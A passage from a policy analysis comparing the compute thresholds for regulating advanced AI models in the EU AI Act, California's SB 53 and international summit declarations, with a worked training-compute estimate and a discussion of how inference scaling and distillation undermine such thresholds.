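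I find the defence of a narrow scope persuasive for laws but weak for the summits. Governments at Bletchley limited their subject to a few models without imposing the strict duties that were supposed to justify the limit. The New Delhi summit dropped the narrow scope, but people with complaints about ordinary AI systems also got only voluntary measures. Singh, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, describe the summits as moving from existential risk to real-world impact, but the declarations were about as undemanding at the end of that shift as at the start.

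### The numbers in European and Californian law

Legislators who wanted strict duties needed a threshold that a company could check before it started training. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested one possibility, the number of calculations used to train a model. They mentioned 10^26 operations, which they thought would cost around $100 million or more at 2023 prices. A developer can plan for such a threshold, and anyone who can pay for that much computing can probably pay for safety tests.

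President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10^26 training operations as a threshold for reporting to the government, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California adopted the same figure in SB 53, in force since January 2026. The law defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The developer of such a model must publish information about it and report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

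The EU chose a lower threshold and gave it a different legal effect. Besides the AI systems defined in Article 3(1), the AI Act regulates general-purpose models and places stricter duties on those "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold if it is comparably capable. California's definition of a frontier model, by contrast, excludes any model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, regardless of how dangerous it is.

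Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines as large as those for breaking the high-risk rules.

A standard estimate shows what the two numbers mean for a particular model. Training text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the software works out how to correct it. So the total is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

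6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

The model's training compute is 3.6 times the European threshold but 36 per cent of the Californian one. The provider would have to notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic risk, but the model would not count as a frontier model under SB 53. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, was almost exactly this size. To cross the Californian threshold, the developer would have to train the model on about 42 trillion tokens, or increase it to 1.1 trillion parameters and keep the original text.

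A model's design can matter as much as its size, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this one used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token, the estimate would fall to 3.6 × 10^24, below both thresholds.

### What training compute misses

The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". Training compute is only a proxy for capability, and a worse one now than when legislators chose it.

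The main reason is inference, the computing a finished model does when it is used. A developer can let a model reason for longer, or have it attempt a problem a thousand times and choose the best answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, points out that this could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as models above it. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but only 10^24 in one that uses much more inference. The second model would be well below both thresholds. Ansari notes that the AI Act's threshold and the revoked American order both ignore inference. California's threshold does too.

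Ord doubts that a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, could make good use of 100,000 times more inference, because the gains level off until researchers find better methods. But an error of a factor of ten or a hundred is enough for a threshold to miss the models it was meant to cover.

Adding inference to the total would be difficult to administer, even though it seems like an obvious fix. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) notes that several organisations might each run part of the same reasoning, perhaps without knowing about one another, and that an agent can store its results for another agent to use later. A regulator would also have to set a limit on something that depends on how customers use the model, so a model could become subject to the law because one user gave it a harder problem.

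Ord's suggestion seems more practical. It would keep the 10^26 threshold and add a lower one, perhaps at 10^24, for models given extra training to benefit from heavy inference. Developers know before release whether they have given a model this training.

Developers can also get round a threshold through distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one and keeps much of the performance at a fraction of the size. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that this separates what a model can do from the original training run. A more basic problem, it adds, is that companies do not always disclose the compute they used, or even keep an exact record of it.

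A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. Few people would call all of these models "frontier" in the Bletchley sense. Better methods also let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so some dangerous models may fall below the threshold.

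These trends give a regulator reasons both to raise the threshold and to lower it. Raising it keeps the class small but exempts efficient models that can do what only the largest could do before, while lowering it covers those models along with hundreds of others. The better choice depends on what the class is for. If the concern is a specific danger, such as help with biological weapons, the threshold should fall as methods improve, as Anderljung and colleagues proposed. It should rise if the concern is unknown dangers in models unlike any before them.

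Ansari still regards compute as a sensible first filter for deciding which models need closer attention. The EU's version suits that role better than California's because the Commission can examine a model and correct the filter if it wrongly included the model or left it out.

### No number in any summit text

The Hiroshima code and the four summits' declarations contain no compute threshold. The European threshold is the closest to an international one, since governments from 27 countries agreed to it, but they were legislating for a union that can demand records from companies and fine them. A summit can do neither, so its members would have to trust each government's account of what its companies had trained. A threshold would also make it immediately clear which countries were giving something up. In 2023 that would have been mainly the United States and perhaps China.

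The question of how to define "frontier AI" may soon return. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Finland, Norway and 20 other countries have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, with the EU's support. The United States opposes international regulation, and President Trump has dismissed existential risks from AI as a "hoax". A monitoring body would have to decide which models to watch, as would anyone carrying out independent checks under Britain's planned Manchester Compact. The "match or exceed" wording would not be enough for inspectors to know which companies to visit. A compute threshold could at least provide a first list, and the tests could come from the Seoul ministers' unfinished work on dangerous capabilities.
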